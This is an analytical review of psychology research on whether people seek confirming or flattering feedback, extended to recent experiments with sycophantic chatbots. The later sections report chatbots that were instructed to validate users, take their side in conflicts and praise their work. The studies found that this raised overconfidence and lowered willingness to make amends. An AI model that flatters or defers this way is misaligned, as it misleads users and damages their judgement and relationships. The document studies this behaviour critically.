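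Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, asked whether depressed people seek familiar feelings as well as familiar judgements. They played six short pieces of instrumental music to 50 depressed outpatients and 50 people who had never had a mood disorder. Each person then chose one piece to hear in full later. Among the patients, 51% chose sad music, compared with 32% of the others. Arens and Stangier report a statistically significant difference between the groups' choices of sad, happy and neutral music (p = 0.042), but their percentages imply a p value of about 0.14, so the difference is weaker evidence than it first appears.

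The reasons differed more clearly. Participants rated how much they had chosen the music because it made them feel good and because it made them feel like themselves. Among those who chose sad music, patients favoured feeling like themselves while the others favoured feeling good, a large gap of 1.34 standard deviations. Patients who chose happy music mostly wanted to feel good.

This fits self-verification, but music contains no judgement of the listener, and "like myself" could mean that the mood was familiar. The patients did not generally want to be sad either. On a seven-point scale, their average wish for sadness in daily life was 1.4, compared with 4.1 for happiness, almost the same as the other participants' 1.1 and 4.2. People may also differ in how well they manage the discomfort of unfamiliar praise. In *Words of Choice*, Hall, Glass and Markant (2025) found that people with better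 strategies for regulating their emotions were more likely to choose positive feedback that contradicted their self-views.

### Blood pressure, faces and collages

Earlier experiments found that almost everyone reports a worse mood after criticism, even people who agree with it. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, suspected that people might be reporting how they thought they should feel. They had 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard give a speech in a simulated job interview. During the speech, two interviewers smiled and nodded, or frowned and shook their heads, then interrupted with praise or criticism.

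Students again reported worse moods after criticism regardless of their self-esteem. But among students with low self-esteem, blood pressure rose more after praise than after criticism, while the reverse happened among those with high self-esteem. This interaction was statistically significant, but the difference within each group was only marginally so.

The researchers recorded faces and posture only at Berkeley. Students with high self-esteem looked much unhappier after criticism than after praise, while students with low self-esteem looked about the same after either. At Harvard, students made collages after the feedback, and professional artists judged the collages for creativity. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise, the only statistically reliable difference in their group across the three measures.

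Ashokkumar and Swann later wrote that praise left people with negative self-views "threatened" and that criticism left them "galvanized". Those words are too strong for such mixed results. It is also doubtful that most of these students had negative self-views. Ayduk and colleagues estimated reactions at one standard deviation below average self-esteem, but that level was still about 4.3 out of 6 at Berkeley and 3.9 at Harvard, above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The students may have thought moderately well of themselves and found the praise excessive.

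Still, the study weakens the simple claim that self-views affect thoughts but not feelings. Ayduk and colleagues accept that blood pressure and facial expressions can reflect disbelief as well as emotion. A student who thinks an interviewer is talking nonsense may tense up without feeling that their identity is at risk.

### The case for putting enhancement first

Some psychologists think self-enhancement is the basic motive and that people seek confirmation mainly when it serves that motive or when praise is unavailable. Sedikides and Gregg (2008) call self-enhancement the self's "key animating principle", an idea they credit to William James. In a 1993 study, Constantine Sedikides examined which questions people asked themselves when reflecting in a neutral setting. According to Gregg and colleagues, the questions mostly suggested a wish for a favourable answer, followed by a wish for confirmation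 and lastly a wish for the truth.

Solitary reflection may be a purer test of what people like to think about, because they don't have to live with a critic or worry about disappointing an admirer. But it also leaves out some of the practical benefits that Swann believes make confirmation worth having. The 1993 ranking is also an average, so it reveals little about the minority whose self-views are negative.

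Gregg and colleagues provide more direct evidence about that minority. They asked students how much they liked hearing, and wanted to discover, things that confirmed their view of themselves. In three samples, students with higher self-esteem wanted confirmation more, with correlations of 0.47, 0.51 and 0.22. This pattern makes sense if people are keener on confirmation when they expect it to be pleasant, but there is no obvious reason for it if they want to preserve their identity whatever it contains.

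Swann's theory allows another explanation. People with positive self-views also tend to be more certain of them, as Gregg and colleagues note, and certainty strengthens self-verification. To separate the two explanations, the surveys would need to compare people who were equally certain of their self-views. The surveys also relied on people to report their own motives, and someone who repeatedly chooses critical friends may not say they want criticism.

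### Believing criticism without wanting it

In a more radical critique, Gregg (2009) accepts that people with negative self-views often choose critics, but denies that this shows a wish to confirm those views. People often do things they don't want to do, such as giving up an evening for paperwork. They might choose criticism just as reluctantly, because they have to believe what seems true to them even when they would rather believe something else.

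Gregg illustrates this with a duckling who believes it is ugly and longs to be a swan. One neighbour thinks the duckling is beautiful and another thinks it is ugly. The duckling is convinced that the admirer is wrong, so if it wants information about its appearance, it chooses the critic, who at least seems well informed, while wishing that the admirer were right. Gregg calls this account raison oblige theory, meaning that reason obliges people to accept what they would rather reject.

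The theory explains several of the conditions above without a separate motive. Hurried people choose praise because they have no time to work out whether it is true. Depressed people and people who are certain of a negative self-view find criticism especially believable. In several experiments, the perceived accuracy of feedback predicted what people chose, but its perceived desirability did not.

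Gregg also reports two studies that distinguished believing criticism from wanting it to be true. In one, 179 participants, mostly female students, imagined hearing flattering or harsh remarks about their personality. Those with lower self-esteem found the harsh remarks more plausible and the flattering ones less so, with correlations of about 0.4. But they also expected to like the harsh remarks less than other people did, and were less keen for those remarks to be true. In the other study, 141 school students and parents imagined that someone called Chris had agreed or disagreed with their view of their own looks or intelligence. Whatever they thought of themselves, they wanted Chris to be right when flattering and wrong when critical.

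These results fit Gregg's account well, but wanting criticism to be true differs from wanting others to recognise what one already believes. A patient with chronic pain doesn't want to be ill, but may badly want a doctor to agree that they are. Swann's claim is mainly about this kind of recognition, which Gregg's question about truth doesn't measure.

In the study about Chris, people with negative self-views were no keener than others to spend more time with a critical Chris, even though they found the criticism more plausible. This is awkward for both Swann, who would expect them to want a critic's company more, and Gregg, whose theory was meant to explain why believable critics attract them. However, only a quarter of those who rated their looks thought they were unattractive, and even fewer people thought they were unintelligent, so the study may have been too small to detect such a preference.

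Gregg argues that people consider feedback worth obtaining only if they think it is true. It is harder for Gregg to explain why people would seek feedback they are already certain is true, since someone who is sure they are bad at mathematics learns almost nothing from hearing it again. One possible answer is that a critic who is right about an obvious weakness may also be right about other things. Experiments could test this by offering people only the familiar criticism.

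### The reasons people gave

To find out why people choose critics, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler ran a 1992 experiment in which people thought aloud into a tape recorder while choosing between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. Some people with negative self-views found the praise tempting at first. One liked the favourable evaluation but was "not sure that it is, ah, correct", and thought the critic seemed to know more about them.

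Raters then sorted the recorded comments by motive. People with positive self-views who chose an admirer cited both enhancement and verification reasons. People with negative self-views who chose a critic cited only verification reasons. Some of these were epistemic, such as feeling reassured that they knew themselves, and others were pragmatic, such as expecting the conversation to go smoothly.

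Gregg doubts that the raters could distinguish reassurance from simple agreement. Swann's team published three comments to illustrate the epistemic category. All three speakers described the critic as accurate in some way, but only one mentioned feeling at ease. The raters also had to infer the speaker's state of mind using a fairly complicated description of the category. These doubts are reasonable, although Swann's theory would predict the one comment about ease.

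Swann's experiments provide stronger evidence against other explanations. Gregg concedes that people probably don't choose critics mainly to change the critics' minds, to get advice on improving, or to find someone with similar attitudes. The remaining question is whether a critic's accuracy matters because it reassures people or only because it makes the critic believable.

Marriage should help answer this, because spouses already know a lot about each other and need less new information. Gregg argues that people will naturally report more intimacy with a spouse who sees them as they see themselves, since that is part of what intimacy means. But people's intimacy with their spouses was unrelated to how perceptive they thought those spouses were, which is surprising if they mainly valued accuracy. Gregg replies that the question was about perceptiveness in general, and that someone can understand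 their spouse well without being perceptive about other people.

### Whether confirmation is rewarding

A third possibility, between Swann's and Gregg's accounts, is that people may find it rewarding to have their expectations confirmed, even unpleasant ones. Arens and Stangier cite research suggesting that confirmation of a self-view is reinforcing, meaning that it makes people more likely to seek it again. On this account, a person who expects criticism is hurt by it but also gets some satisfaction from having predicted it.

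Ashokkumar and Swann describe a study by Wood and colleagues that fits this idea. People with low self-esteem were anxious after succeeding, apparently because success surprised and unsettled them. But surprise could have that effect without any special need to protect an identity. Passing a driving test might unsettle someone who expected to fail, because they now have to drive. To show that confirmation of the self matters in particular, researchers would need to compare it with confirmation of equally confident predictions about other people or events.

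The accounts also make different predictions about praise from a trustworthy source. A more credible admirer should help if people reject praise because they don't believe it, but could make things worse if they reject it because it threatens their self-view. Pinel and Swann found in an unpublished 1999 study that people with negative self-views became more anxious when credible sources flattered them. Gregg suggests they were distressed because they still could not believe the praise, but it is unclear why a more credible source would make that disbelief more painful.

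*Says Who?*, by contrast, provides some support for the credibility explanation. In its two preregistered experiments, 342 adults learned that their feedback came from either a student or an experienced psychologist. The researchers argued that people prefer confirming feedback because they find it more accurate, and reported results in line with their expectations.

Praise can also become easier to accept when it comes from the same source. In experiments on romantic relationships that Ashokkumar and Swann review, people with low self-esteem felt happier after writing about why their partner had admired them, and some benefits lasted for two weeks. In another study, people with low self-esteem enjoyed compliments as much as others did when they thought of them as being about specific behaviour. "You explained that clearly" is easier to believe than "you're brilliant" and challenges a low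 opinion of oneself less, so the result is consistent with both Gregg's explanation and Swann's.

Neither side denies that people with negative self-views can enjoy praise but disbelieve it, and choose a critic instead. The remaining dispute is whether these people would still choose the critic if they found the admirer just as believable.

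## Which chatbots people choose, and what their reasons show

Experiments on chatbot preferences usually compare a chatbot that agrees with users to one that stays neutral or argues with them. Researchers rarely ask participants beforehand what they think of themselves, so the main clues to participants' motives are the reasons they give for their choices and the exact differences between the chatbots.

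People liked computers that flattered them long before they could hold a conversation with one. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes an experiment by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which people liked a computer more, and performed better, when it flattered them in writing than when it criticised them or gave no feedback. Another team found that only people with a lot of experience with computers reacted to a computer's flattery much as they would to a person's. Modern chatbots can also take the user's side in a quarrel, and most of the recent experiments are about this kind of support.

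### Affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies between January and April 2026 for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The 3,075 participants held 12,766 conversations with chatbots about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits.

The researchers made three chatbots from GPT-4o and gave them all the same instructions on tone and format. They told the sycophantic chatbot to agree with the user's views and support them. They gave the neutral chatbot no instruction to take a side. Because models tend to agree with users anyway, a second run of the model removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's drafts. The challenging chatbot had the neutral prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

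In the fifth study, 500 Americans described a situation they wanted advice on and had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, in random order and without labels. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% or so expected by chance. The reported statistics imply that about 25% and 20% chose the other two, so nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that was not designed to affirm them. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people rated their likelihood of reusing a sycophantic model 13% higher.

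People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it "understood me best". Compared with those who chose the challenging chatbot, they were also more likely to say theirs was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. This is the study's clearest sign of self-assessment, because these people seem to have wanted an independent judgement even if it went against them.

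These choices differ from what people say they want from AI. In the first study, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. In the second, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot about a problem and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from a person than from AI | How much more the sycophantic chatbot gave than the neutral one |
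|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The sycophantic chatbot was therefore best at providing what people mainly look for in friends and family. Its largest advantage was in esteem support. This fits self-enhancement, because recognising someone's strengths is a form of praise. But esteem support also includes validation, which could mean agreeing with whatever the person already thought.

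### Three weeks with the same chatbot

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots, and the rest used none. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood from the start than people who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster, although the increases were small in both groups. Mood and certainty stayed level or fell slightly. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increases could not have come from the chatbots accumulating information about their users. People may have become better at explaining themselves or more comfortable with the chatbot.

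By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. In the third study, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort, though this effect was also small.

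Three weeks of affirmation did not noticeably improve people's opinions of themselves. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves against the average person only 0.06 standard deviations more favourably than the neutral group did (p = 0.263), and the reported figures suggest the true effect was no larger than about 0.17. They also rated themselves 0.11 standard deviations more favourably against specific people they knew, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.080).

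If the chatbot had mainly given people praise they believed, their self-ratings should have risen at least a little. But the laboratory studies of mood and accuracy showed that people can enjoy a compliment without believing it. The chatbot also mostly affirmed decisions, and someone who hears that they were right to skip a wedding has little reason to conclude that they are a better person than most.

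### What "it understood me best" could mean

The most common distinguishing reason for choosing the sycophantic chatbot is consistent with self-verification, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot's view of people matched their views of themselves. People can also feel understood because someone speaks well of them. Students in Seih and colleagues' study, for example, reported feeling better understood by a favourable evaluator.

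Agreeing with someone's account of a conflict is also different from confirming their view of their own traits. Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother money and asks a chatbot whether she was right. The chatbot says she was, and that setting limits takes strength. If she thinks of herself as strong, the reply praises her and confirms her self-view. If she thinks of herself as selfish, the reply contradicts her self-view, even though it agrees with her decision. She might choose this chatbot in either case and say that it understood her.

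The instruction to agree with users and support them is also ambiguous when someone writes "I've been a terrible friend". The people who preferred the sycophantic chatbot could therefore include some who liked hearing that they were good friends and others who liked having their guilt taken seriously.

People might also like agreement for reasons that have little to do with their self-image. Most people enjoy talking to someone who shares their opinions, and talking to a chatbot that does not argue takes less effort. The participants who said their chatbot was the easiest to talk to may have meant only that the conversation was pleasant or took little effort.

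In the three-week study, the researchers also tested what might explain why people with the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to turn to AI for advice. Feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a good mood all helped to explain it statistically, but feeling more certain did not. The result for certainty may not count against self-verification, because Swann's theory says that confirmation makes people more confident that they know themselves, and the researchers asked only about certainty in a perspective on a problem.

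They also found that the effects did not depend on social ties, agreeableness or trust in AI. These tests did not include self-views, even though the three-week study collected self-ratings before the first conversation. The researchers have published the anonymised data, so someone could check whether people who rated themselves lower felt less well understood by the sycophantic chatbot. The check would be rough because the ratings compare people with the average person and don't cover the particular qualities a conversation touched on.

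### Comparisons with ordinary chatbots

The neutral chatbot in these studies was unusual because the researchers had removed its validating language. Ordinary chatbots already affirm their users a good deal, so a preference for affirmation over neutrality doesn't show whether people want more affirmation than they already get.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) summarises an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

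People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee, who writes an AI-assisted blog, gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how similar the ordinary and validating chatbots were. Each person used only one chatbot, so the experiment measured how much people liked the one they used, not which one they would have chosen.

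Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. Another, which they call objective, had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed a four-day working week, social media moderation and single-use plastics with one of these versions.

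The objective chatbot got the worst ratings. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, versus 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, versus 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also trusted it less than the ordinary one, even though it was much better at keeping to correct answers under pressure in separate tests. Naveed and Fain note that truthfulness was the quality people in an international survey most often said they wanted in AI. People may sincerely want a truthful chatbot and still dislike it when one disagrees with them.

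Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, but the experiment had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a modest difference. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how warmly it spoke, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its opinions. People's views on plastic bags are also rarely an important part of their self-image, so these ratings provide little evidence about either motive.

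A separate test by Naveed and Fain is more relevant to the difference between flattery and self-confirmation. They gave each version arguments, mathematical work and poems to assess, sometimes with a remark from the user about the work. They then used another model to judge whether the remark had made the feedback more positive. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the remark had this effect, so 50% would mean it made no overall difference.

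| What the user said about the work | Objective | Ordinary | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| They really liked it | 65.2 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| They had written it | 64.4 | 79.5 | 80.8 |
| They had not written it | 48.0 | 45.6 | 37.6 |
| They really disliked it | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The ordinary chatbot was usually kinder about work the user had written, which looks like flattery. It was almost always harsher about work the user disliked, which looks more like deference to the user's opinion. The test did not include users who said they disliked something they had written, as a writer who doubts their own ability might. In that case, one tendency would make the chatbot kinder and the other would make it harsher. So an "ordinary chatbot" in a preference experiment may be praising some users and agreeing with the self-criticism of others.

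### Advice before a decision

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied whether people choose the chatbots that distort their decisions most. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest a sum. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, a more sycophantic one before others, and none before the rest. The more sycophantic chatbot had an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

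Both chatbots were biased. The ordinary one was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the person's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Even so, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than using no chatbot.

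After each conversation, people rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use the same one again later. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though this evidence was weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

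Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies, so the comparison probably reflects a choice that real users might face. But most of the decisions had little to do with anyone's character, and participants could earn money by getting many of them right. Gregg and colleagues' review also found that people tend to prefer accuracy to praise before a decision, so these participants had good reason to value information over support. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they are a bad mother has different reasons for asking than these participants did.

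In all three sets of experiments, affirmation beyond the ordinary level did little or nothing to please people, while Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot and Hall and Hart's challenging one both received somewhat less approval. Self-verification and self-enhancement can each explain why extra praise has so little effect. Under self-verification, people stop welcoming praise that exceeds what they believe about themselves. Under self-enhancement, people would like any praise they could believe, but extravagant praise is hard to believe. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether people with lower self-views reach their limit sooner, even when everyone finds the chatbot equally credible.

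### When flattery stops seeming warm

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, looked for this limit in more detail. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply to the person involved. The replies had five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative (polite, limited support), sycophantic (praising the user and taking their side) and hyper-sycophantic (glorifying the user's point of view).

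People trusted the AI most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative, and both ratings fell as the validation became stronger. They also generally found affirmative replies warmest, but in personal relationship conflicts, hyper-sycophantic replies seemed warmer than sycophantic ones. Yu and Rau suggest that people in an emotional conflict may take even excessive validation as support from an outsider.

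Participants answered as though the AI were speaking to them, but the conflicts were invented. The AI was praising them for things they had not done, so the praise could hardly confirm or contradict how they really saw themselves. Self-verification is therefore unlikely to explain why trust fell. A simpler explanation is that people stopped believing the AI, since they increasingly agreed that it was siding with them just to please them, or would have sided with them even if they were clearly wrong. This fits Gregg's argument that people reject praise because they find it implausible.

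The five levels also increased agreement and praise together, so it is unclear which of the two people tired of. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides some evidence on this from three samples totalling 877 people, who read conversations between a chatbot and another person and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their answers formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

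Readers who saw more excitement in the chatbot tended to think better of it, while those who saw more obsequiousness thought worse of it. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Chatbots may therefore be popular more for their enthusiasm than for their compliments. But these readers were judging compliments given to strangers, and people may enjoy flattery in their own conversations that they would find embarrassing in someone else's.

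### Validation or coaching

Some researchers have come closer to a critical test by comparing chatbot preferences among people with different self-images. Kemp, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for love and support in digital places*, ran three experiments in which participants read scenarios and real output from AI companions designed for emotional support. The researchers drew on the theory of unconditional positive regard, associated with the psychologist Carl Rogers, who believed that people benefit from acceptance that does not depend on how they behave. They were interested in incongruence, Rogers's term for a mismatch between a person's self-image and their experience, or between who they are and who they want to be.

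People with an incongruent self-image were more eager to use the AI companions and felt more connected to them. In the second experiment, they showed more interest in companions that offered validation. In the third, people who did not have an incongruent self-image but habitually hid their feelings were more interested in companions that offered coaching.

This seems to support the compensatory version of self-enhancement, the idea that people who think less of themselves want more approval. But someone can have a fairly good opinion of themselves and still fall short of an ambitious ideal, so incongruence is not the same as a negative self-view. Validation can also leave a low self-opinion unchanged. A companion that says "it makes sense that you feel like a failure" accepts the feeling without denying the failure. A coach that offers ways to improve may even confirm the person's belief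 that they aren't good enough yet.

Neither kind of companion told users they were right to think badly of themselves, so the experiments cannot show how many people would choose one that did.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 undergraduates ranked three chatbots for personal advice: a warm, non-judgemental friend, a structured coach, and a standard chatbot such as ChatGPT. Students with higher well-being were more likely to prefer the friend, while the coach was most popular among students with middling well-being. If low well-being and an incongruent self-image usually go together, this is roughly the opposite of what Kemp and colleagues found. However, the students ranked the chatbots from descriptions, and the well-being questionnaire measured how often they had good and bad feelings, which may have little to do with what they think of their abilities.

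*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a theoretical paper, cites a study suggesting that people with lower self-esteem tend to overvalue validation from AI and treat it as evidence of their competence or worth. This would fit poorly with self-verification theory, which predicts that they would doubt such validation more than other people do. But the paper describes the study only briefly, and people with low self-esteem may welcome praise for qualities they are unsure about, even if they reject it for qualities they are certain they lack.

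### No critical test with a chatbot

No known experiment has measured chatbot users' self-views, including negative ones, and varied whether the chatbot agrees with those views. The closest is still Swann's 1989 experiment, in which a computer supposedly analysed women's personalities but could not discuss their problems or offer sympathy.

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), researchers gave 238 people invented predictions about their own behaviour, half positive and half negative, and presented them as the work of an AI, an astrologer or a personality test. People found the AI's predictions highly believable without any evidence that the system worked. The researchers linked this belief to age, conscientiousness, paranormal beliefs and attitudes to AI, but not to whether a prediction matched the person's self-view.

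In *Reflecting the Self*, researchers measured two sides of narcissism in older adults and showed them either an empathic or a cold robot. Those high in narcissistic admiration, the self-promoting side, felt more recognised by the robot and liked it better, whether it was empathic or cold. Those high in narcissistic rivalry, the more hostile and defensive side, felt less recognised, mainly by the empathic robot. However, the study varied the robot's manner, not whether it agreed with people's views of themselves, so the finding about rivalry could reflect distrust of warmth in general.

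Without a critical test, the 54.6% majority for the sycophantic chatbot could reflect very different preferences. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of an ordinary sample think well of themselves. If 78% of those people chose the sycophantic chatbot, they would account for the whole majority, even if nobody with a negative self-view chose it. But people with negative self-views might have chosen it more often than anyone else, or at the same rate as others but for a different reason, such as hearing that their self-criticism was justified.

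Experiments with human evaluators can't fill this gap, because the theories give conflicting reasons to expect people to react differently to a machine. A chatbot will not end a friendship or a marriage, so people who avoid critics for fear of rejection may be more willing to hear criticism from it. But a chatbot that overrates someone rarely causes the practical trouble that a boss or spouse would, so that person has less reason to correct it. If people also find an AI's judgements unusually believable, those who dismiss compliments from friends might accept them from a chatbot, or they might accept its criticism just as readily.

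## What affirming chatbots do to people's view of themselves

Flattery from a chatbot should make people rate themselves more highly, provided they believe it. A chatbot that confirms their self-views should make them surer of their ratings without changing them. Chatbots tend to have a consistent manner, such as being cheerful and patient, and users might also come to see themselves as more like the chatbot, whatever it says about them.

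The table shows how each process should affect someone who thinks they are dull and someone who thinks they are good company.

| What the chatbot does | Person who thinks they are dull | Person who thinks they are good company |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters them, and they believe it | Self-rating rises, and they become less sure of their old view | Self-rating rises if there is room, and they become surer |
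| Confirms their self-view | Self-rating stays low, and they become surer | Self-rating stays high, and they become surer |
| Has an outgoing character of its own | Self-rating moves up towards the chatbot's | Self-rating moves towards the chatbot's, up or down |

### How a belief gets firmer without changing

Suppose someone thinks they are about a 3 out of 10 as a writer, but would not be surprised to learn that they were a 1 or a 5. Each time a chatbot agrees with them, they treat the reply as independent evidence that they are about a 3. Their estimate stays the same, but they become more certain of it. This is a mistake, because the chatbot based its rating on theirs.

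*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes this problem mathematically. A rational person judges a hypothesis by how well it predicts the examples they see. A sycophantic AI draws its examples from p(d|h*), the distribution implied by the user's own hypothesis h*, instead of from the real one. If the user doesn't realise this, the examples will make h* look better even when it is false. For example, someone who is 70% sure they are dull might hear an example that seems twice as likely if they are dull as if they are not. Their odds go from 7:3 to 14:3, which makes them 82% sure.

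The same paper tested the idea by asking people to work out a hidden rule about numbers. The 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Another group saw random sequences that fitted the true rule but often contradicted what they expected.

However, a rule about numbers isn't part of anyone's identity, and nobody starts the task with years of evidence about it. A few agreeable replies should do less to strengthen a belief that someone has held about themselves since school.

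### Politics and feeling better than average

The best evidence that chatbots make people see themselves more favorably comes from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about politics.

In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, a second with a version told to validate their perspective, and a third with a version told to question their beliefs. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini, and tested chatbots that gave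 facts separately from chatbots that only agreed or disagreed.

The sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that these chatbots also made people's political views 4.04 percentage points more certain and 2.68 points more extreme. The disagreeable chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme, and the ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity.

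The higher self-ratings are what we would expect from flattery. Rathje and colleagues told the chatbot to affirm a person's perspective, not to praise the person, but being told that your view of gun control is thoughtful is close to being told that you are intelligent. The rise in certainty looks more like confirmation, but people became more certain about gun control, not about their intelligence.

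The third experiment suggests that agreement alone may not strengthen a belief much. Most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were came from one-sided facts, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. When the chatbots gave no facts, people's views ended up about equally extreme whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them. If self-views work the same way, telling a user "yes, you're bad with money" would strengthen that belief less than listing the user's overdrafts. But a chatbot usually has only the information the user has given it, so the user would already have most of those facts in mind.

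People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This could make flattery more effective, since people are more likely to believe a compliment from a source they consider fair. But they were probably judging bias by how much the chatbot's opinion differed from their own. If so, someone who thinks they are stupid would suspect a chatbot of bias when it calls them clever.

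### Why three weeks of affirmation might do less

The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found no significant rise in how people rated themselves against the average person. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what they compared the sycophantic chatbot with. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot that discussed the same kinds of personal problem. Rathje and colleagues used a chatbot that argued with people about politics and a conversation about pets. Being argued with may lower people's opinion of themselves, so comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the argumentative one could exaggerate the effect of affirmation. Comparing it with the conversation about pets avoids this problem, but talking through a serious political issue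 may make people feel clever whether or not the chatbot agrees with them.

The topics may matter too, because being told by a chatbot that it's fine to sleep too little doesn't give people a reason to feel more intelligent than average. The timing also differed, and a temporary lift is easier to detect after one short conversation than by comparing surveys taken three weeks apart.

The results may not conflict. If the four groups in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment were about equal in size, each had around 270 people, and a difference had to be about 0.17 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That is roughly the largest effect consistent with the three-week results. The three experiments combined could detect a smaller difference, so a real rise of about 0.1 standard deviations would fit both studies.

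The evidence on certainty is similarly mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. In personal conversations, being challenged may reduce people's certainty more than being affirmed increases it.

### Being in the right

Cheng and colleagues measured whether people think they behaved well in a quarrel, which is closer to everyday self-image. The final version of their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, includes three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

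In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. Cheng and colleagues steered them towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly so that participants' opinions would have room to change.

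The table shows the estimated effect of affirming replies, compared with disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What people rated | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
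| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

These are large effects for one short exchange. After affirmation, people's belief that they were in the right was 62%, 43% and 25% higher in relative terms, and their willingness to make amends was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. Cheng and colleagues examined participants' messages to the other person and found that 75% of those in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming condition.

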